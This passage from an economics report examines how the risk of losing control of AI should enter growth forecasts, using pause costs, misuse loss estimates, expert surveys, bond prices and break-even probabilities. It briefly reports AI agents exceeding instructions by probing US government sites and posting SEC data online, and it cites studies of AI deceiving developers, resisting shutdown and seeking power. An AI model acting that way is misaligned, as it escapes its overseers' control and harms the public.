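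When firms move money from AI capacity to verification, they have less AI, but agents divert less of it, so useful output stays about the same while the chance of a common loss falls. A small shift raises welfare whenever diversion creates shared risk and the feedback is not too strong. In a numerical example, the level of verification that firms choose for themselves more than halves the weight on the proxy score, but agents still divert 37 percent of capacity. A forecaster who treats verification only as an added expense would miss the gain from funding it by spending less on AI capacity.

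### Delay as a cost of keeping control

Efforts to control AI can also delay its development. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models as reports of misbehaving agents mounted. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites, in one case by posting information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

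OpenAI's 11-day pause was its second halt in three months, and the company said it expected to "hit pause" again. A single pause of that length makes little difference to a ten-year forecast, but repeated pauses could slow AI progress enough to change the path of economic growth.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

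The effect of a recurring wait depends on how long a generation of AI takes to build:

**pace with waits ÷ pace without = time to build ÷ (time to build + wait)**

Suppose a new generation takes half a year, each one raises output by 1 percent, and the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. Output starts at 100.

| Wait after each generation | Generations in ten years | Output after ten years |
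|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 149 |
| 14 days | 18.6 | 147 |
| 60 days | 15.1 | 142 |
| 90 days | 13.4 | 139 |
| No new AI at all | 0 | 122 |

The 90-day waits reduce output in the tenth year by about 6 percent and remove a third of the gain from AI. A single 11-day pause would reduce output by less than 0.1 percent. Because the waits add up, the twentieth generation arrives almost five years late.

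A legally required wait of fixed length between AI generations slows progress most when progress is fastest. If AI could build its successor in 30 days, adding a 90-day wait would cut the pace to a quarter. Such a law is meant to slow rapid progress, so it would change forecasts of explosive growth far more than Acemoglu's estimate, which depends mostly on how firms use existing AI.

The table probably overstates the cost of the waits. A company could sell its new model during the wait and continue its research with older ones, and many firms are still learning to use the previous generation. The table also leaves out the benefit of a lower chance of failure. If, without waits, there is a 20 percent chance of a failure that leaves output 40 percent lower after ten years, expected output is 137. In terms of output alone, the 90-day waits would break even if they reduced the chance of failure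 to about 4 percent, and the 14-day waits if they reduced it to 17 percent.

Commentators disagree about whether such short waits would reduce the risk at all. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Amodei regards a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

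Under the table's assumptions, a five-year halt followed by progress at full speed would leave output at 135 after ten years, only 4 points lower than with the 90-day waits. The economic difference between pacing and pausing is therefore smaller than the political one, at least over a decade.

### What misuse could cost

The closest thing to an official estimate of the cost of misuse is the OECD's range of $11 billion to $85 billion for one serious AI failure, but that range also covers malfunctions.

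Other institutions have focused on how AI changes the threat of cyberattacks. BIS's *A Mythos moment?* (2026) warns, as the European Central Bank has, that the costs may favour attackers. The IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) calls the risks to financial stability "nonlinear", meaning that the damage need not grow in proportion to the threat. Forecasters therefore can't safely estimate future losses by multiplying the cost of past attacks by the expected increase in their number.

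Larger estimates exist, but they are older and do not concern AI. The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) modelled an attack on a major payment system that would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The American loss is about 13 times the OECD's highest figure because payments would stop across the whole economy and the effects would last for years. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, which would cost between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*.

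The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* unusually gives a probability for this scenario, roughly 3.3 percent a year, or once in 30 years. A $3.5 trillion loss at that rate averages about $117 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of world output. But most of that risk existed before advanced AI, and a forecast of AI's effects should include only the increase. If AI doubled the chance of such an attack, it would add $117 billion a year to the expected loss.

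There is no reliable baseline for estimating the increase in cybercrime costs. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares 27 estimates of the current cost. It points out that uncertainty about this figure makes it hard for developers to tell when a new AI capability would cross a damage threshold.

Individual attacks give some idea of the damage misuse could cause. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage from two 2017 worms, which spread by themselves and destroyed data, at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. AI could help more groups build the kind of software such worms need. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a week-long blackout affecting around 100 million people, 10,000 times more disruptive than any past cyberattack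 on a grid. If all work stopped in the affected area, the lost output would be roughly $170 billion, twice the OECD's highest figure.

These amounts measure different things, and a forecaster can't simply subtract them from GDP.

| Estimate | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | $11 billion to $85 billion | One serious AI failure in the United States, whether a malfunction or an attack |
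| Lloyd's | $3.5 trillion over five years | Lost GDP worldwide after one attack on a payment system, without AI as the cause |
| GovAI, on worms | About $1 billion and $10 billion | Economic damage from two past attacks |
| GovAI, on cybercrime | A yearly total | Money stolen or extorted, the cost of responding, and spending on defence |

Stolen money is a loss to the victim, but the thief can still spend it, so output may not fall. Spending on defence can even raise GDP, although people would be better off if they didn't need it. The yearly total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Ransoms are a particularly poor measure of lost output. CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes that Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021, a figure that doesn't reflect the fuel the company couldn't deliver. Lloyd's measured its scenario in GDP, so its estimate is the easiest to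 compare with a growth forecast.

At least one study has included AI cyberattacks in an economic model. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's summary, a severe threat reduced GDP more in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China, Japan and India, and the price of every region's exports fell relative to the price of its imports. None of the growth forecasts in earlier sections subtracts a loss from AI-enabled attacks, and the OECD reports its own estimate separately from its growth projection.

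To use the OECD's range, a forecaster would also need to know how often such failures will happen. One failure a year at the top of the range would cost the United States about 0.3 percent of its annual output, and one a decade would cost a tenth of that per year on average.

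## Adding failure probabilities to published forecasts

A forecaster who wants to include failure needs a probability, and experiments on AI systems can't yet provide one. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown. They judged the risk "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the odds. None of the studies closely matched real use, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Forecasters can instead ask people what they expect, or look at bond and share prices.

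### What the surveys ask

People who work on AI call the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Surveys define the event more carefully, but each defines it differently.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The newest results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from the institute's monthly panel, which answered in May and June 2026.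 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters answered questions about catastrophes from any cause.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power | 100 years or no limit, depending on the wording | 5% or 10% | 19.4% for the wording with the 10% median |
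| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.08%, 1% and 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 5% and 10% | – |
| Experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event | By the end of 2050 | 62% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | By the end of 2050 | 70% | – |
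| Experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable harm to society | By late 2030 | – | 21.5% |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 6% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 1% | – |

### Why a forecaster can't average the answers

Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and a $100 billion loss in the same category, but these events differ too much in size to be grouped together. At $10 million per life, the value Jones uses, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the other threshold. The published percentage doesn't show which threshold the experts had in mind.

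Their 24 risks also overlap. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take no extra precautions. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. But an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so combining the risks this way would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

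Different surveys can also contradict each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that a major harm event, if it happens by 2050, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62 percent chance they gave such an event by 2050 yields about 16 percent by 2031. Yet Saeri's experts gave a 21.5 percent chance by 2030 to an outcome that requires far more deaths and covers only one category of risk. Part of the difference may come from comparing a median with a mean, and part from counting harm to society that has no price.

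Wording affects the estimates even within one survey. Grace and colleagues got a median of 10 percent when they asked researchers about people's inability to control advanced AI, but 5 percent when they asked about future AI advances in general, although the general question includes every disaster that the narrower one covers. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. That is good evidence that the typical researcher doesn't consider the risk negligible, but it leaves the number uncertain by a factor of two.

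The choice of respondents makes a bigger difference. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of participants in one forecasting exercise put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10 percent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment that high, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner cite research finding that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

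Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree sharply about AI risk can produce a probability that hardly anyone believes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The simple average is 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters often use to combine probabilities, gives 1.7 percent. A forecaster could justify either, but the choice would change the expected loss about sixfold.

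If respondents answered the same question and a forecaster trusts them all equally, the mean is the right number for calculating expected output, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of failure. For the version of the question that mentions control, the mean is 19.4 percent and the median is 10 percent, so using the mean would nearly double the expected loss. However, a few careless answers can distort the mean more easily than the median. A forecaster would do better to choose one survey whose event, period and assumptions about AI progress match the forecast, then repeat the calculation with a much higher and a much lower probability.

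### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

Investors risk their own money, so market prices might be better evidence than a questionnaire. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks at the real interest rate, the return on safe lending after inflation.

Suppose people's utility has a curvature of 1, so that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Someone who lends a dollar gives it up now and gets it back with interest next year. People will lend only if the interest makes up for three things:

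- ρ (rho), their impatience, because they would prefer to consume now.
- g, the growth of their consumption, because a dollar will matter less to them when they are richer.
- δ (delta), the yearly chance of extinction, because they may not be there to spend the money.

The rate at which they are just willing to lend is given by

**1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g) ÷ (1 − δ)**

and for small values this is close to

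**r = ρ + g + δ**

If impatience and growth are each 1 percent a year, the real interest rate is 2 percent, near its recent level in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be about 31 percent. If growth stayed at 1 percent but there was a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 7 percent.

High interest rates therefore can't show whether investors expect AI to go well. A 7 percent rate is equally consistent with 6 percent growth and no danger, or with 1 percent growth and a 5 percent chance of extinction. Low rates seem more informative, because they suggest that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why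 Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

The evidence linking real interest rates to expected growth is better than the evidence linking them to extinction risk. Using survey data from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher where and when forecasters expect faster growth. No comparable data exist for extinction risk, so that half of the argument depends on theory and on studies of how people save when they expect to die sooner.

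Growth may also raise rates less than the formula implies. If AI creates new products that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable even to the rich, and they would keep saving. Uncertainty lowers rates too, because people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor.

The risk of a disaster that people survive lowers interest rates, whereas the risk of extinction raises them. In the example with 1 percent growth, a 5 percent chance that everyone's consumption halves next year would lower the real rate from 2 percent to about −3 percent, because people would pay heavily for a safe asset that still pays out when they are poor. If investors feared both extinction and a severe partial failure, the two effects could cancel and leave interest rates looking normal.

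### Bond prices around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests whether news about AI moves interest rates. It studies US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual returns to buyers of the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

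The drop was concentrated around 17 dates when users of the forecasting website Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Across all 30 dates, the result is statistically significant over the 15 trading days before and after each release, but not over 30 days once the researchers correct for testing many bonds.

The simple formula implies that good news about AI should raise yields. If the formula is right, investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points per release, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, by about 0.1 percentage points per release. Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and abundance so great that money no longer matters.

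The second explanation is hard to believe on its own. Unless other news raised the chance again, 30 such reductions would total almost 3 percentage points, so investors would have started with a yearly chance at least that high. With real interest rates around 2 percent, that chance alone would exceed the rate, and the formula could not also include positive contributions from impatience and growth.

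Other economists explain the fall in yields without assuming that investors became pessimistic about growth. AI might enrich wealthy people who save much of what they earn, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model of unequal households in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The blog post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields instead rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

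The results are good evidence that investors consider AI important for the whole economy. But forecasters can't derive a probability of failure from these results, because the same fall in yields could reflect less fear of extinction, more fear of a disaster that people survive, or only a greater demand for saving.

### Relative prices leave extinction out

Nobody collects on a bond or a share after human extinction. Suppose one asset will pay $100 in 2040 and another will pay $200, and investors come to believe that extinction has a 10 percent chance of happening before then. Both prices fall by 10 percent, and the second asset still costs twice as much as the first. So comparing the prices of assets that pay out in the same year shows only what investors expect if people survive.

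Andrews and Farboodi use this to test their result. Around model releases, the price of ordinary long-term government bonds rose relative to that of inflation-protected bonds. A change in the chance of extinction can't affect their relative price, so investors must also have changed their expectations for worlds in which people survive.

High AI stock prices are an equally poor guide to the chance of extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against a sudden advance in AI that increases total output by half but leaves the typical household poorer. The insurance is worthless if the advance kills everyone, so the price premium on AI stocks shrinks as the chance of extinction rises.

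| Yearly chance of a sudden advance | Share of advances that end in extinction | Price of AI stocks, in years of dividends | Price of other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same prices because both include a 0.8 percent yearly chance of an advance that people survive. The last row adds a 0.2 percent yearly chance of extinction, or about 2 percent over a decade, which an investor could hardly detect from stock prices.

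AI agents wrote almost all of the paper, and Chen admits in a preface that its proposition about households blocking AI development is wrong as stated. The prices in the table don't depend on that proposition, and readers can check the ones for other stocks by hand using the paper's formula.

### The break-even probability

Since neither surveys nor markets settle the probability, a forecaster can turn the question around and ask how likely failure would have to be to cancel the gain from AI. Let G be the gain if AI stays under control and L the loss if it does not, both as percentages of output without AI. Expected output, with output without AI set at 100, is

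**(1 − p) × (100 + G) + p × (100 − L) = 100 + G − p × (G + L)**

It equals 100, the level without AI, when

**p = G ÷ (G + L)**

The next table applies this to the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, which differ in how much work AI does by 2030. They attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so the results are only an illustration.

| Loss if AI fails | Modest (gain of 1.6%) | Substantial (gain of 8.3%) | Extreme (gain of 32.4%) |
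|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of output | 24% | 62% | 87% |
| 20% | 7% | 29% | 62% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 14% | 39% |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 24% |

If failure would reduce output by 20 percent, the modest scenario is worse on average than having no AI once the chance of failure exceeds about 7 percent. In the extreme scenario, the threshold is 62 percent. The same formula can be applied to Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.16 percent in ten years. The threshold is then 5.5 percent if failure would reduce output by 20 percent, and about 1.1 percent if it would eliminate all output.

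Dividing the actual probability of failure by the break-even probability gives the share of the expected gain that failure removes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow. Even if the catastrophe would destroy the whole economy, that risk removes only 5 percent of the expected gain in the modest scenario. If progress is rapid, their median is 1 percent, which removes 4 percent of the expected gain in the extreme scenario. By these numbers, leaving catastrophe out of a forecast for 2030 makes little difference.

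It makes more difference by 2050. In the institute's economic survey, the economists' forecasts imply US output of $54.7 trillion in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with $43.7 trillion in their unconditional forecast. The break-even chance of a total loss is 20 percent. The experts' 5 percent would lower expected output to $52 trillion and remove a quarter of the difference. (Some of the economists may already have allowed for failure in their growth forecasts, in which case this counts it twice.)

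Moderate failures matter less than their probabilities suggest. The experts' answers imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031 of an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. Damage of $100 billion is 0.3 percent of a year's US output, so if the event cost that much, the expected loss would be about 0.05 percent of output. An event that met only the death threshold could cost much less, and a severe attack could cost more. At $1 trillion, the expected loss would equal about 6 percent of the gain in the substantial scenario but almost a third of the gain in the modest one.

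### Why the risk should rise with capability

The extreme scenario would be by far the safest bet, as each row of the break-even table suggests, only if the loss were the same in all three scenarios and the probability of disaster did not rise with the gain. The experts' probabilities of disaster are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. They explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller accidents might prompt governments to act first, but governments would also need enough time between the warning and the disaster.

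The loss should also rise, because AI does far more work alone in the extreme scenario and fewer people could take over from it. The example below uses invented probabilities and losses to show how much this could matter.

| Expected gain in output | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 5% chance of losing 20% in every scenario | 0.5% | 6.9% | 29.8% |
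| 1% chance of losing 5%, 5% chance of losing 20%, and 20% chance of losing 80% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 9.9% |

If the risk of failure is the same in every scenario, the extreme scenario is ahead of the substantial one by 23 points. If the risk rises with capability, the lead shrinks to 3 points. The extreme scenario would keep most of its lead if reliable AI instead made failure less likely as it improved, as it might by finding security flaws before attackers do. The comparison therefore depends on how capability affects risk, which the original model leaves out.

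Nor is the break-even probability a recommended level of risk. In Jones's models, people who dislike risk refuse such gambles at much lower probabilities.

### What a 10 percent risk does to the median

A forecaster who reports a median, as the survey of economists did, hides most of this risk. Suppose failure has a 10 percent chance and is worse than every outcome in which AI stays under control. The worst tenth of all outcomes are then failures. To reach the middle, another 40 percent has to come from the successes, which make up the other 90 percent:

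**0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44**

The overall median is therefore the 44th percentile of the outcomes under control. The next table is based on the assumption that outcomes under control are normally distributed around the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent gain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Effect of AI on output | No risk of failure | 10% chance of losing 20% | 10% chance of losing everything |
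|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Mean | 8.3% | 5.5% | −2.5% |
| 25th percentile | 5.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 5th percentile | 1.7% | −20% | −100% |

A business deciding how much office space to rent could reasonably plan around the median of 7.7 percent, since the outcome will probably be close to it. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing failure needs the mean and the 5th percentile, because the median is the same whether failure eliminates a fifth of output or all of it.

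### From a yearly risk to a total

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a failure happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays constant at h, the chance of at least one failure in T years is

**1 − (1 − h)^T**

If the probability of failure is 1 percent a year, the cumulative probability is 9.6 percent after 10 years, 22 percent after 25 and 53 percent after 75. Multiplying 1 percent by the number of years is nearly right for 10 years but gives 75 percent for 75 years.

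Forecasters can also convert a cumulative risk into a yearly one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which studies the danger of engineered pandemics, converts a 3.65 percent risk between 2023 and 2100 into about 0.05 percent a year, and a 30.1 percent risk over the same period into 0.46 percent a year. Applying this method separately to each period gives the yearly risks implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's medians.

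| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.11% a year |

These rates are approximate, because the median answers for different dates may come from different people. Under rapid progress, the yearly risk is about twice as high before 2050 as after it. Spreading the 10 percent total evenly to 2100 would give a 1.4 percent risk over the next ten years, whereas the rates in the table give 2.1 percent. Short forecasts therefore cover a larger share of the century's risk than their length suggests.

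A yearly rate is also easy to combine with a growth forecast. If failure would destroy all output, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of failure lowers expected growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is as much as AI adds in the Congressional Budget Office's projection. Under the same assumption, the slow-progress rates would offset between a fifth and a half of that contribution. They would offset less if most of the economy survived.

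A constant hazard rate is a simplification. The rate should fall over time if developers learn from each year's incidents, but it could rise if they keep releasing more powerful systems.

### Is the probability too small to matter?

A forecast can reasonably leave out failure when its probability is far below the break-even probability. Including failure adds little if it would remove 5 percent of a gain that economists can't estimate to within a factor of ten. In the modest scenario, a 0.08 percent chance of a total loss by 2030 is low enough to leave out, but a 1 percent chance is not, because it would remove almost two-thirds of the gain.

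Whether a probability is large enough to include also depends on whose estimate it is. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, would have to include it. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over the decade, it reaches about 3.4 percent by the start of 2030, which is enough to remove almost half of the gain in the substantial scenario.

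A forecaster who leaves failure out of expected output is assuming that its probability is zero, which has less support than 1 percent among the people surveyed. Nobody can verify these probabilities, and some economists would say that a forecast is more scientific without such guesses. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing the break-even probability, which requires a gain and a loss but no estimate of how likely the loss is.

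### Is the horizon too short?

Over two years, even the rapid-progress rates imply only about a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe. An economist forecasting next year's GDP can ignore that risk, just as economists ignore the risk of a large asteroid strike. Smaller failures are harder to dismiss over the same period because attacks and malfunctions already happen, but each one costs little compared with the size of the economy.

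The argument fails when someone uses a short forecast to judge a decision with long consequences. The Anthropic scenarios stop at the start of 2030. If companies deploy AI widely in 2029 and lose control of it in 2033, the forecast includes a year of gains and none of the damage. An analyst who leaves out later losses should leave out later gains too, and should not describe the forecast gains as the benefit of deploying AI. The argument doesn't apply to a ten-year budget projection or an estimate of output in 2050.

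### Is GDP meaningless after extinction?

An economist can reasonably forecast GDP for worlds in which people survive and report the chance of extinction separately. After extinction, nobody could measure GDP or have any use for the figure. Entering zero for output would also make extinction look like a very deep recession, when most people would consider it far worse. Bond and share prices already reflect only the futures in which investors survive, since investors care only about payments they will be alive to receive.

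A GDP forecast that assumes alignment and control succeed covers only some of the possible outcomes, and a reader who thinks it covers all of them will overestimate the expected benefit of AI. Forecasters also have little incentive to correct this mistake, because people can check a forecast only if they survive, so an economist who ignores extinction will never get a worse score for it.

The objection doesn't apply to failures that people survive. After a cyberattack that stopped payments for a month, the statistics agency would still publish GDP, and the forecast would be wrong in the way that forecasts ordinarily are. After a gradual loss of control, GDP would still have a value, but the forecaster would need to subtract the output that people could no longer use.

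## Forecasts conditional on whether AI stays under control

Forecasters can publish several forecasts and state the condition for each, so that a failure of alignment or control is neither ignored nor hidden in an average. Existing scenarios are a convenient starting point because they already differ in what AI will be able to do, but forecasters still have to add whether it stays under control. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), written for the OECD, describes four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It presents all four as plausible and assigns them no probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey did ask for probabilities, but its three scenarios also differ only in capability.

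### Splitting each scenario three ways

Suppose a survey describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. For each, it asks for the probability of control holding (none of the three kinds of failure occurs), of a partial failure, and of a catastrophe. It then asks for average output and employment in each case.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Output and employment (the number of people in work) are for 2036, with 100 as the level without AI. For simplicity, a catastrophe leaves no jobs and no output that people can use. Slow and moderate progress each have a 40 percent chance, and rapid progress has a 20 percent chance.

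| AI progress | Outcome | Chance within the scenario | Overall chance | Output | Employment | Overall chance × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Control holds | 95% | 38.0% | 102 | 100 | 38.76 |
| Slow | Partial failure | 4.5% | 1.8% | 98 | 99 | 1.76 |
| Slow | Catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | Control holds | 90% | 36.0% | 108 | 97 | 38.88 |
| Moderate | Partial failure | 9% | 3.6% | 96 | 96 | 3.46 |
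| Moderate | Catastrophe | 1% | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid | Control holds | 75% | 15.0% | 130 | 85 | 19.50 |
| Rapid | Partial failure | 20% | 4.0% | 90 | 88 | 3.60 |
| Rapid | Catastrophe | 5% | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | | **100%** | **106.0** | **94.4** | **105.96** |

The last column adds up to the unconditional mean, so the survey can check each respondent's answers by asking for an overall average first and comparing it with this total. Someone who fills in the table this way but gives an overall average of 110 has contradicted themselves, because 110 is the mean the table would produce if control always held. The respondent believes failure is possible but left it out of the overall average, which made that figure 4 points too high.

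The check works only if the survey asks for means. The median outcome in the table is 108, and there is no simple way to calculate it from the medians of the branches.

Failure removes about a third of the gain under slow progress and almost half of it under rapid progress. In the rapid case, more people have jobs after a partial failure than when control holds, because in this example firms rehire people to do work they no longer trust to AI. Employment figures alone would therefore make the failure look like an improvement.

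Readers could also mistake a conditional forecast for an estimate of what a policy would achieve. Someone who learned in 2036 that control had held should expect output of 109.1, the average across the three branches where it holds. Failures are more common under rapid progress, so this news would lower the probability that progress had been rapid from 20 percent to 17 percent. A policy that guaranteed control without slowing AI would leave that probability at 20 percent and raise average output to 110. Researchers can ask for a forecast of output under such a policy by telling survey respondents to suppose that the guarantee exists, but respondents then have to imagine something nobody knows how to provide.

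The table also takes a lot of work to fill in. A respondent has to give 20 numbers for a single year: two for the chances of the scenarios, six for the chances of the outcomes, and twelve for output and employment in the branches that people survive. Also asking for a low and a high estimate of each output and employment figure raises the total to 44. The Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey already took eight hours with three scenarios, and tired respondents give careless answers.

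Researchers could assign each respondent only one level of capability. They could then check whether the group's answers were consistent with its overall average, but not whether any one person's answers were consistent. Fixed branches also suit some people better than others. The blog post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* observes that people often disagree because they divide up the world differently. An economist who thinks everything depends on whether one company dominates AI would struggle to express that in this table.

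### Failures that anyone can observe

"Control holds" is a useful condition only if people can agree afterwards whether it was met. A forecaster could define a partial failure as any of these events before the end of 2036:

- AI is a main cause of an event that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage.
- A regulator or court forces a developer to withdraw a widely used model for at least 30 days because of serious harm it has caused.
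- A government halts the training or use of advanced AI nationwide for at least 90 days, for the same reason.

Forecasters could define a catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major risks.

The numbers in the first definition come from a survey on disease outbreaks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. If each life is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, so the two thresholds describe harm of similar size. Forecasters could choose a lower threshold, such as $100 billion, but partial failure would then be more likely and cost less on average. They therefore have to fix the threshold before estimating output.

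A permanent loss of control is harder to define than a death toll. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests measurable warning signs. One is that AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year, or prevent at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This test also covers misuse, because a government that deliberately used AI against its opponents would meet it.

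Another of their warning signs is an incident costing more than $5 million in which developers have to try to disable an AI system that has been seeking power, for example by hacking or acquiring resources. That sum is far too small to affect GDP, so a forecaster could revise the probabilities after such an event but could not use it to define an economic failure.

Halts and withdrawals can reveal failures that people stop before the losses become enormous. They are also evidence that people can still stop AI, so the definitions above count them only after serious harm. A precautionary pause should be counted as a cost of keeping control. The forecaster should name a panel in advance to decide which kind of halt occurred.

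The difference between forecasts with and without a halt also doesn't measure the effect of the halt itself. Suppose forecasters expect output to average 95 if a government halts AI and 107 if none does. Much of that 12-point difference would come from whatever prompted the halt, because governments would mostly order one after something had already gone wrong.

Definitions based on large events miss harm spread across many smaller events. A thousand AI-driven frauds costing $2 billion each would do twice the damage of the $1 trillion event, but none would meet the definition. A forecaster can include this harm by adding a yearly total to the definition, if someone collects the data, but failures that nobody notices are harder to include.

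### Government scenarios that vary control

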